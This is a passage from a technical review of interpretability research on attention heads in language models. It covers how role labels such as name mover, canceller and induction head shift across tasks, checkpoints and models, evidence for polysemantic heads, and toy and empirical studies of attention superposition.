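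Wang's more demanding test used antonyms and capitals in Pythia-410M. Removing either group of cancellers raised the logit of the right capital, by 0.14 for one group and 0.23 for the other. On antonyms, removing the modular cancellers had no clear effect (+0.03), but removing the hierarchical cancellers lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56. The hierarchical cancellers, which opposed the right answer on number rules, therefore supported it on antonyms.

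The heads behind this reversal are probably not the ones that Wang examines most closely. All three modular cancellers, L11H4, L12H0 and L14H3, are also hierarchical cancellers, so the difference between +0.03 and −1.56 must depend on the other three hierarchical cancellers, L10H8, L13H1 and L19H15, perhaps in combination with the first three. Removing L11H4, the paper's example of a single head that changes roles, lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 0.069. The confidence interval excludes zero, but the effect is very small compared with the group's.

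Wang also measured different outputs in different tasks. On the rules, Wang compared the right label with the wrong one. On antonyms and capitals, Wang measured only the right answer's logit. If an ablation lowers every word's logit by 1.56, the model's prediction doesn't change. The antonym result would be much stronger if Wang had compared the right antonym with plausible wrong ones.

Even if the sign of a head's effect really changes, the head may still be performing the same operation. Almost all of L11H4's direct opposition to the right label came from what it read at the example labels. When Wang kept its attention weights but shuffled which values they applied to, 82% of the opposition disappeared on hierarchical rules and 52% on modular ones. L11H4 might process the example answers the same way in every task, with an effect that depends on whether the right answer is among them. Nobody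 has tested this on the antonym prompts.

### Heads that change jobs during training

During training, a head's weights change, so it can acquire or lose a job altogether.

Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads began with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

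Yin and Steinhardt consider whether the heads abandon induction for a more useful mechanism or keep it and add others, which would make them polysemantic. Yin and Steinhardt object to the second explanation because ablating function-vector heads without high induction scores still damages few-shot learning. But this ablation excluded only the top 2% of induction heads, and most function-vector heads score fairly high on induction without reaching that threshold. Many of the ablated heads could therefore still perform some induction. A better test would be to ablate the converted heads in the finished model while it continues repeated text.

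When a head loses its role during training, a different head sometimes takes it over. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the name task in Pythia models over 300 billion training tokens. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost that role late in training, just as L11H0 became more of a successor head.

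The overall method for completing the name changed much less. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that passed the test for each role, then used path patching to measure how much of that role's effect went through them. These shares generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the name mover and copy suppression heads together. An explanation of the circuit can therefore remain accurate even when its list of heads is out of date. The evidence comes from one simple task and one family of models, and the method itself might change on a harder task.

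Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked at what became of former induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Of the heads that were induction heads either at first or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. Each final circuit had only three or four heads, so a difference of one head changes this figure a lot. Some individual heads did change greatly, however. In OLMoE, L7H15 initially gave the induction target 165 times as much attention as an average position, but only 3 times as much by the end.

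Ablations showed that the former induction heads that became attention sinks no longer mattered for induction, while those that became duplicate-token heads still did, probably because finding the earlier copy of a token is a step in induction. A detector based only on the induction pattern would miss the contribution of these duplicate-token heads.

Different heads can also matter for the same task at different stages of training. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia-14M distinguishes the meanings of words like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Ablating L2H0 did more damage early in training, and ablating L2H1 did more damage later. They tentatively describe this as "passing the baton". (The paper numbers layers and heads from one, so it calls these heads (3,1) and (3,2).)

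The two heads may never have done the same job. When the researchers changed the phrase to something like "friendly sort of lamb", L2H0 still attended to "friendly", but L2H1 attended mainly to "of". L2H1 may therefore be close to an ordinary previous-token head, useful here because the informative word usually comes just before the noun. The model is also poor at the task. Distances between its representations explain only 15% of the variation in people's judgements of how related the meanings are.

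### What a label has to specify

A role label is reliable outside the study that produced it only if it names the model checkpoint, the task and the measured output. For example, L4H6 is a name mover in Pythia-160M after 10 billion training tokens but not after 40 billion. L11H4 is a canceller in the final version of Pythia-410M, on prompts with number rules, when the measure compares the right label with the wrong one. Calling it just "a canceller" could lead readers to assume that it opposes right answers in general.

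As with copy suppression, a label that describes an operation usually transfers better than one that describes a contribution to a task. In GPT-2 medium, L19H1 attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit, which makes it the most important head for getting the right answer, even though it is classed as a "negative" mover. The description "lowers whatever it attends to" also held when Merullo and colleagues made the head attend to the wrong colours, as it lowered their logits. But the description doesn't specify where the head will attend. Without this intervention, L19H1 gave most of its attention to the first token and usually less than 5% to the colours.

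## One head, several behaviours in ordinary text

Comparing tasks reveals only the jobs that those tasks require. Some researchers have therefore studied single heads across the full distribution of text, without choosing a job in advance. They found that a label based on one task can omit a head's other, unrelated jobs, such as completing acronyms in the case of L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B. The label can also describe only one instance of a wider job, as "negative name mover" did for L10H7. A head with more than one valid role label is a multi-role head, and if its behaviours are unrelated, it is also polysemantic.

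### Three behaviours in a four-layer model

In 2023, three researchers studied L1H4, a head in a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, trained on a mix of web text and code. In earlier work on how the model completes documentation inside Python code, this head had acted like a previous-token head at some positions and like an induction head at others. To see what else it did, they recorded its attention on 5,000 texts from the training data. This gave about 5 million rows, each showing how the head divides its attention at one position.

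They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention. Most often, the head attended to a few tokens just before the current one. The next most common groups were "inactive" rows, where it attended to the tokens that mark the start or end of a text, and rows that fitted none of the rules. When the current token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fitted no rule. In many of these rows, the head attended to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

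To check that the behaviours mattered, the researchers then built prompts for three of them. At the position where each behaviour occurs, they made the head attend only to the start token.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Average probability of the right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
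| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Ablating the head at other positions in the same prompts had little effect, so the damage wasn't due to the head being important in general. In the last row, accuracy understates the effect, because a token can lose half its probability and still be the most likely.

This is good causal evidence that L1H4 does several useful things, though only on prompts that the researchers wrote to elicit those behaviours. The induction prompts, for example, used just three pairs of target tokens. The researchers couldn't explain how the weights produce the different patterns, so two of the patterns might come from one mechanism.

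### Attributing features to heads

Sorting attention rows by rule requires a list of behaviours. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) started from the heads' outputs instead, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small.

At each position, a head in GPT-2 small produces a vector of 64 numbers, the weighted sum of its values, before $W_O$ maps it back to the residual stream. The researchers joined the vectors of all 12 heads in a layer into one vector $z$ of 768 numbers. The autoencoder approximates it as

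$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. In every layer, no more than about 21 features were active at a position on average.

Since $z$ keeps the heads side by side, each $d_i$ consists of 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all slices:

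$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

In a layer with three heads, slices of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would give shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With 12 heads, an even split would give each head 0.08. One feature that the researchers attributed to L7H9 has a share of 0.49.

A second calculation shows which earlier token activated a feature in a particular text. In "suspects, aged 16 to", for instance, one feature is active because of "16" and raises the logit of "17", which makes it a succession feature.

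### A survey of 144 heads

For each head in GPT-2 small, one of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest shares and judged whether they were related. All ten were related for 14 heads. Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, 4 had features in exactly two categories, and the other 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

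The person who inspected the features mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had already studied, but still recovered several known roles. All ten features of L6H9 were about induction, and eight of the ten for L3H0 were about duplicate tokens. For other heads in Wang and colleagues' name circuit, the features suggested something else:

| Head | Role in the name circuit | Main features in the survey |
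|---|---|---|
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | phrases about reasoning and justification |
| L9H0 | backup name mover | abstract concepts, such as actions related to eyes |
| L9H9 | name mover | copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| L10H2 | backup name mover | copying digits, completing web links |
| L10H6 | backup name mover | official titles |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | completing words after a capital letter |

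Some of these mismatches may be superficial, since titles and capital letters often accompany names. Phrases about reasoning are harder to connect with steering attention away from a repeated name. The researchers suggest that the name task may not be the main function of some heads in the circuit.

The researchers also tested L10H2 without the autoencoder. One set of prompts required the model to repeat a digit, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and another to continue a shortened web link with plausible random-looking characters (base64). They ablated each of the 12 heads in layer 10, and L10H2 had the largest effect on the loss in both cases. L10H2 is a convincing example of a polysemantic head because predicting the characters of a link isn't copying, although copying digits and copying names could be one job. Similar checks on other heads gave messier results, often because the researchers'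 first description of a behaviour was too broad.

The 90% estimate is less certain than this example. Kissane and colleagues consider it a lower bound, because a head's ten most prominent features could all belong to one role even if the head has other, less prominent roles. But the estimate also depends on how broadly one defines a task. All ten features of L5H10 track the topic of the text and promote related words. The researchers counted this head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but they acknowledged that "context head" might cover them all.

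Features that nobody can interpret are another possible source of error, but they can't account for most of the mixed heads. About 20% of a random sample of features were unclear. If every head had a single role and each of its ten features had a 20% chance of looking unrelated, all ten would look related for about 15 heads, close to the 14 in the survey. However, about 82 heads would have one or two exceptions, and the survey found 8.

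In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) relabelled even L3H0, whose features fit its old label fairly well. In sentences where a word such as "doctor" occurs twice, L3H0 attended to the earlier copy 51 times as strongly as it attended to a random earlier token when nothing was repeated. When Balogh tested tokens that hadn't occurred before, L3H0 still gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier text every time, so Balogh relabelled it as a head that attends to earlier text in general. But the induction head L5H5 gave the same result. A head that attends to repeats still has to attend somewhere when there are none, so this test can't show that L3H0 has no preference for them.

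### "Inhibition" in half of the sentences

The autoencoders also helped explain how the name circuit represents the position of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues had left open. Kissane and colleagues found features in layer 5 that are active on a repeated token and depend on whether its first copy came before or after the word "and".

To test this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. The altered sentences had different names and extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured relative to deleting these outputs. When they only changed "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The signal is therefore much more specific to the wording of the prompts than the word "position" suggests.

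This finding also suggests that the label "S-inhibition head" is too narrow. Kissane and colleagues examined how one of these heads, L8H6, passes the layer 5 features on to the name mover L9H9. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the features lower the name mover's attention to the name after "and", which is John. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", they raise its attention to the name after "and", which is Mary. "Inhibition" describes only the first case, but L8H6 directs the name mover towards or away from the name after "and" in both. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variance in the part of the attention score that the researchers analysed, so other information is involved too.

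### How a larger model divides its attention

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. About 60% of it went to the start of the text, line breaks and other sinks. Oskin excluded this part and divided most of the rest among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 positions back, to an induction target, or to content words further away.

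By this measure, 1 head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head gave only 23% of its remaining attention to its most common operation. Induction, the best-studied role, accounted for less than 4% of the attention across the model.

However, a head with diffuse attention doesn't necessarily have several roles. A head that always attends to the subject of the sentence would count under several operations, because the distance to the subject varies. The averages also can't distinguish a head that splits its attention equally between two operations at every position from one that switches completely between them depending on the context.

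The number of pure heads also depends heavily on the categories used. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads were nearly pure, and all of them attended to nearby tokens. This is the same difficulty as with L5H10, except that here the data stayed the same.

### Induction on sounds and meanings

Counting attention by distance doesn't show why a head attends where it does. The HeadVis tool from Luger and colleagues combines several kinds of evidence about one head. Its published code samples the texts on which a head is most active and texts from each lower tenth of the head's activity, so users don't see only the extremes. Anthropic's internal version also lets researchers type in their own sentences.

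HeadVis also uses a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed to explain individual attention scores. Write the residual stream at the current position as a sum of features $p_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and at the earlier position as a sum of features $r_n$ with strengths $b_n$. The score before scaling is then

$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\; p_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, r_n \;+\; \text{remainder},$$

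where the remainder contains constants and whatever the features fail to capture. Each term pairs one feature of the current token with one feature of the earlier token. Sorting the terms by size gives a readable list of reasons for the score. The list doesn't explain the attention weight completely, because the softmax also depends on the scores of all other positions.

Luger and colleagues applied this to the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In its output, the head maps a feature for a line break to a feature for predicting one, so it differs from ordinary induction only in what counts as a match. Other heads match antonyms, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. "Induction head" is still a reasonable label for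 all of these if it means a head that matches features instead of tokens.

Oskin found something similar in Mistral-7B, where heads in the middle layers copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. These heads don't simply choose the occurrence with the most similar wording. In one novel, they completed "to pay the" with "coach", copied from "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene. When the heads were right and copying from the longest match would have given the wrong word, the occurrence they chose usually shared no preceding token with the current text.

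### The line-width head

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to break lines in text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old emails. The model has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the length of earlier lines. Some early heads attend from each line break to the previous one and help compute the width of the line between them.

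When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these line-width heads in ordinary text, they found three behaviours:

- **Line breaks:** the head attends from a line break to the previous one, as in the earlier study.
- **Years:** the tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words:** the head often attends from a later part of a long word to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

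A head can still represent different tokens similarly, so the researchers also compared its internal vectors. They took the token pairs for which the head wrote the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. The researchers had already assigned each pair to a behaviour using a simple rule about tokens, so the clusters weren't a product of the labelling.

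Luger and colleagues treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score. Handling years and split words might even be one job, since in both cases the head joins parts of something that the tokeniser separated. Digits and pieces of words have different embeddings, which alone could produce two clusters. Against this, the features that the head treats most like a feature for years are all about years. In any case, neither behaviour is obviously connected with measuring the width of a line, so the head probably has at least two unrelated jobs. The evidence covers attention and internal vectors, but not how much each behaviour affects the model's predictions.

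The year behaviour also has a cutoff. When the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly to the "1" only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the list of contributing features had suggested this limit, and the researchers don't explain it. The rule behind the behaviour is therefore still unknown, even though the behaviour is easy to recognise and name.

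Gurnee and colleagues had already found that some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a common format for listing changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that were very disruptive, such as ">>" and "}}", mostly came from code. Unlike attending to the parts of a year, attending to "@@" is plausibly part of the same job as attending to line breaks, because "@@" can also mark where to start counting characters.

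### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues found a group of heads that Claude Haiku 3.5 uses to answer multiple-choice questions. When asked for the year in which the Second World War ended, the model represents the option "1945" with a "correct answer" feature. The heads attend to that option and copy its letter, "B", to the output. Kamath and colleagues named heads for their roles on the prompt under study and didn't expect those to be the only roles. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread called a head an "answer selection head" if answer selection was "at least one mechanism" it implemented.

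The queries, keys and outputs of one such head formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters, which suggested that its behaviours were related. It had first looked like another case of unrelated behaviours because its most active texts included no multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues then examined the features behind individual attention scores. The head was involved in classifying the sentiment of a passage in one text, and in working out what a speaker in a dialogue would say next in another. In both texts, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it when the model was about to produce something that matched.

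The features were different each time. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. This left open whether the head has one role or many similar ones.

The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's $W_K$ and looked for other features that $W_K$ mapped to a similar direction. Two features that are perpendicular in the residual stream can be identical after this kind of multiplication. For example, a matrix that adds the first two coordinates of a vector maps both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to the same place. The features that were closest after the multiplication also marked some kind of relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular before it. The query side showed the same pattern.

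This is the best evidence that the head has one general function, because it suggests that the QK circuit treats these different markers as equivalent. A comparison with random features would strengthen the evidence, since a head compresses the residual stream into far fewer dimensions, which forces some features close together.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description is too vague to test properly, because almost any token a head attends to could count as "relevant". A usable description would have to specify in advance which tokens the head won't attend to.

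### Same-set suppression

The last of the four heads in the HeadVis study attends mainly between places, people and teams. In several examples it connected the less closely related pair, although it had first seemed to connect things that belong together. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", even though the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote to explore this, the head attended from "Europe" to the one country in a list that wasn't European, and from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid.

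They then generated 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in one country, when only four were. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

This behaviour comes from the head's query and key weights. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 after the researchers subtracted the means. After the head turns the country into a query and the city into a key, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head attends to the foreign city because its score is roughly neutral, while the scores for the country's own cities are negative. This "suppression" lowers attention, unlike copy suppression, which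 lowers a token's logit.

In real text, the pattern is much less clear. Some of the examples where the head was most active had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have identified part of what the head does with places, not a separate behaviour like those of the line-width head.

One reason is that what matters may be the information an earlier head wrote at the attended token, rather than the token itself. In the text about Zambia, for example, the head attends from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a". The researchers found that an earlier head writes information about Zambia at "a", taking it from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity.

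Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the head's attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits the idea that the head avoids matching places. But with the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27. Being a different country from Zambia therefore explains only some of the attention when the country is "Ivory Coast". The 98% success rate on constructed sentences didn't show that the head was well understood in ordinary text, because each of those sentences contained exactly one place that didn't belong.

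### Extra jobs and wider jobs

A task-based label can be incomplete or too narrow, and these errors have different consequences. If the line-width head has several unrelated jobs, its label is true but incomplete. Ablating the head to stop the model from measuring lines may also affect how the model processes years, which nobody could predict from the label. If the answer-selection head has one general job, its label is too narrow. Ablating that head may also affect other tasks, but we could predict which ones from a better description of the job.

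Broadening a head's label is an improvement only if the new label can be used to make predictions that could fail. "Moves information from earlier tokens" is true of every head, so if labels that broad were acceptable, no head would be polysemantic. Researchers tested "copy suppression" by deleting everything else that L10H7 does, and most of the head's effect remained. There is no equivalent test yet for the answer-selection head.

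A direct test of whether a head does unrelated jobs would be to find a separate set of weights for each behaviour and check that the sets together reproduce the original head. Luger and colleagues propose this test for the line-width head but haven't run it.

It also isn't clear how common either problem is. Luger and colleagues chose their four heads because earlier work had studied them or because they looked interesting, so they are not a representative sample. The HeadVis pages that Lin and Chanin published let readers examine many more heads, but they all draw on the same collection of text, so a behaviour that is rare in that collection could be missing from a head's page.

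## Why one head can hold several roles

A head can do unrelated jobs because it can write in many directions. Luger and colleagues compare a head with an MLP neuron, which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron that is active for both Korean text and academic citations writes along that vector in both cases, so later components need other neurons to tell the two apart. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, so it can use different ones for different jobs.

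Neurons can get around this limit in at least two ways, neither of which a head needs. Chen and Olah (2024) trained one-layer models with a penalty that kept most neurons inactive. One neuron responded to "it's", "and/" and "many of", and no other neuron distinguished between them. The model still made sensible predictions in each case because it combined the neuron's output with what was already in the residual stream. In another model, where the MLP's output replaced the residual stream, one neuron was weakly active for personal pronouns and strongly active for the "m" in "diplomacy", and the model used the difference in strength to predict the next token.

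### Two jobs in two dimensions, then three

Suppose a head has only two dimensions, so its queries, keys and values are pairs of numbers. It has two jobs:

- **Prices:** from a number, it attends to "€" and writes that the number is a price.
- **Brackets:** from ")", it attends to "(" and writes that the bracket is closed.

The query for a number is $4\sqrt{2}\,(1, 0)$ and the key for "€" is (1, 0), so their score is 4 after the usual division by $\sqrt{2}$. The query for ")" is $4\sqrt{2}\,(0, 1)$ and the key for "(" is (0, 1), which also gives 4. The value vectors are (1, 0) for "€" and (0, 1) for "(". All other queries, keys and values are zero. The output matrix $W_O$ maps (1, 0) to a price direction in the residual stream and (0, 1) to a bracket direction perpendicular to it.

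In the text "Who paid (€50)?", preceded by a start token, the head can attend to six positions at "50". "€" scores 4 and the other five score 0, so "€" gets $e^4/(e^4+5)$, or 92% of the attention. The head writes 0.92 in the price direction and 0.02 in the bracket direction. At ")", it writes 0.02 and 0.90 in those directions. A later component can distinguish the two jobs from the head's output alone.

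Suppose the head also has a third job, which is to attend from "?" to "Who" and write that the question is about a person. Every vector the head writes lies in the plane of the price and bracket directions, so the third job can't have a direction perpendicular to both, however large the residual stream is. If the new job uses the diagonal between them, its query is $4\sqrt{2}\,(0.71, 0.71)$ and its key and value are both (0.71, 0.71).

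| Current token | Output with two jobs (price, bracket) | Output with three jobs (price, bracket) |
|---|---|---|
| "50" | 0.92, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.17 |
| ")" | 0.02, 0.90 | 0.17, 0.87 |
| "?" | no job here | 0.59, 0.59 |

At "?", a component that reads the price direction receives a signal of 0.59, although a question mark has no price. The head also does its old jobs less well. From "50", it now gives 22% of its attention to "Who", which adds a false bracket signal.

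Placing the three directions 120 degrees apart would work better. A match for one job would lower the scores for the other two, so little attention would go to the wrong token. But each job would still write about half its strength, with the opposite sign, in each of the other two directions. Later neurons could filter out these negative signals, but if another component wrote a real price signal at the same position, the two would partly cancel.

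Attention heads in real models usually have 64 or 128 dimensions, so a few simple jobs fit easily in one head. But a job such as copying any name may need many dimensions, because the output has to distinguish between the names.

Even jobs in perpendicular directions aren't fully independent, because they share one softmax. If the price and bracket jobs were both active at the same token, "€" and "(" would each score 4 and get just under half of the attention. Two separate heads could each give their target over 90%. Sharing a head therefore does the least harm when both jobs are rarely needed at the same position. The competition can also be useful. If "(" scored 8 and "€" scored 4, the head would attend to the bracket when there was one and to the currency sign otherwise. Luger and colleagues don't know how often real heads use such priorities, because they have mostly studied one pair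 of tokens at a time.

Polysemanticity is therefore an observation, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. The head with two jobs is polysemantic without superposition, because its output is enough to tell the jobs apart. Adding a third job introduces superposition, since the head then has more jobs than perpendicular directions, and later components may need other information to separate them. Luger and colleagues haven't determined which kind their line-width head is.

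### When several heads share one function

Attention superposition is the reverse of one head holding several roles. Several heads share one function, and none of them shows it clearly. Both can occur together, with each head contributing to several functions and each function depending on several heads.

One reason for a model to share functions in this way is that, as described earlier, a head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also wrongly promotes "keep … in bay". Jermyn, Olah and Henighan (2023) trained small one-layer transformers on such patterns. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models encoded each pattern across at least two heads.

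Two heads can handle three such phrases if both attend to "keep" for one of them. Suppose head A attends to "keep" from "in" and "under", and head B attends to it from "at" and "under":

| Current token | Heads attending to "keep" | Logit of "mind" | Logit of "bay" | Logit of "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | A | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| at | B | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| under | A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The right word has the highest logit each time. But by itself, A looks like a head for "keep in mind", and B looks like a head for "keep at bay". "Keep under wraps" appears only when their outputs are added, and ablating A would make the model predict "keep under bay".

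It's debatable whether the early toy models really showed superposition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that the researchers who proposed the idea later doubted their example. Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, explain that the two heads in an earlier model had divided the work cleanly, which looked more like building a complex feature from simple ones than superposition. They propose instead that a model may have to share a function between heads when the right output depends nonlinearly on several earlier tokens, for example if a word should follow only when two others have both appeared.

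Jermyn, Olah and Conerly (2024) then built a model with known functions. They generated five attention patterns and five OV circuits at random, and trained a single matrix to mix them into two heads whose combined output matched that of the original five. The trained matrix arranged the five functions in a regular geometric pattern over the two heads, much as a network arranges features when it stores more of them than it has dimensions. This happened when the OV circuits were sparse but usually not when they were dense. The experiment shows that two heads can approximate five, but the model received the attention patterns as input, whereas a transformer computes them from queries and keys.

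### The search in language models

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. They would count a behaviour as a case if it were hard to interpret in any one head but clear in several heads viewed together. They would also like to find a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else when strongly active. The heads that together measure line width don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself.

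Several earlier findings are suggestive but don't meet this standard. *Summing Up the Facts* points out that models often have several heads that appear to do the same job, such as the name movers. That could simply be duplication. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), heads in the second layer of a small transformer had the same attention patterns on average but often differed on individual sequences, and their effects weren't additive. The paper offers superposition as a hypothesis.

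The most systematic evidence comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M, with about 6,000 small units instead of 12 heads. For each unit, they counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of it. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. According to the main text, several heads contribute to only about 25% of the units, which matches these figures only if two heads don't count as several.

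This evidence holds only if the learned units are the ones the model uses. Even if they are, a function shared between heads can still be found by studying one of them. One unit that performs induction on the word "you" comes almost equally from L5H0 and L5H7, but He and colleagues found that both are induction heads. Anyone who studied either head alone would probably have identified the function.

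Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, come closer to an explanation with an intervention. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts, each of which can span all the heads in a layer. In layer 1, L1H1 is the obvious previous-token head, but several other heads also attend to recent tokens. Removing one part of the query weights greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other parts had no visible effect.

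The heads don't seem to be copies of each other. Their OV circuits mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, so each head may carry different information about the recent past, though the measured differences are small. L1H1 also has more than one behaviour. It gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The same part of its query weights also combines with another part of the key weights, which makes the head attend to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Most other heads in the layer also do this, at different distances.

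This is good evidence that heads in one layer can share a function while each has several functions. But Bushnaq and colleagues reserve "attention head superposition" for layers that perform more computations than they have heads, and they didn't show that here. L1H1 is also easy to recognise as a previous-token head on its own, so the behaviour isn't hidden in the way Luger and colleagues require.

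### Sharing work on known factors

Nobody has a complete list of the functions that a language model's attention layers perform, so it's hard to prove that several heads share a function. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 paper, avoids this problem by using training data with known structure.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) describe data of this kind in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Five hidden processes, called factors, run side by side. At each step, three of them each emit one of 3 symbols, and the other two each emit one of 4. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations has its own token. The transformer receives only the tokens, with no indication that five factors produce them. To predict well, it has to track the likely state of every factor.

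The state of each factor has three dimensions, one of which is redundant because probabilities sum to one. Tracking the five factors jointly would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, whereas tracking them separately takes only $5 \times 2 = 10$. When the factors were independent, the transformers learned to use about 10 dimensions, with each factor in its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others.

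The ICML study found that an attention head may specialise in updating one factor, work with other heads to update one, or contribute to updating several at once.

This freedom exists because the update to a factor depends only on the sum of what all the heads write in its subspace. If an earlier token should contribute 0.6 to some factor, two heads could write 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.9 and −0.3. All three splits give the same prediction, but the heads would look very different if examined individually.

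The arrangement that develops depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the "spectrum" of the process, meaning the eigenvalues of the matrices that generate the data. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains that these eigenvalues determine how the influence of an earlier token fades with distance. In some processes, this influence also switches between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head that writes the same thing for a token regardless of its distance can't reproduce the switching, but two heads with opposite OV circuits can do so together.

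The ICML study introduces "effective subspace attention" to recover the shared computation. This measure combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write in one factor's subspace, giving a single number for an earlier position's total contribution to that factor. These totals can match the theoretical prediction precisely even when the individual attention patterns look meaningless.

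The study is therefore strong evidence that independent functions can share heads in a trained transformer, and that an unreadable head may be part of a precise computation. Applying the measure to a language model would be much harder, because researchers would first have to know which subspace belongs to which function. Without knowing this, they could not tell whether an unreadable head is polysemantic, part of a shared circuit, or a sign that they have divided up the computation wrongly.

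### When two behaviours count as one role

Whether a head is polysemantic also depends on how one counts roles. One could count two behaviours as a single role if the head writes by the same rule in both, if one rule predicts when both occur, or if it's impossible to remove one without the other. Each criterion sometimes gives an answer that few researchers would accept, as the examples of induction across languages and answer selection show.

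Suppose a text contains "water bottle", and a head later attends from the French word "eau" to "bottle". If we define a head's role by what it writes, this is the same role as ordinary induction, because the head copies the token it attends to in both cases. The answer-selection head also has one role, since it always copies the content it attends to. Both answers seem reasonable, but name movers copy too, so a head that completed names in one text and repeated sequences in another would also have a single role.

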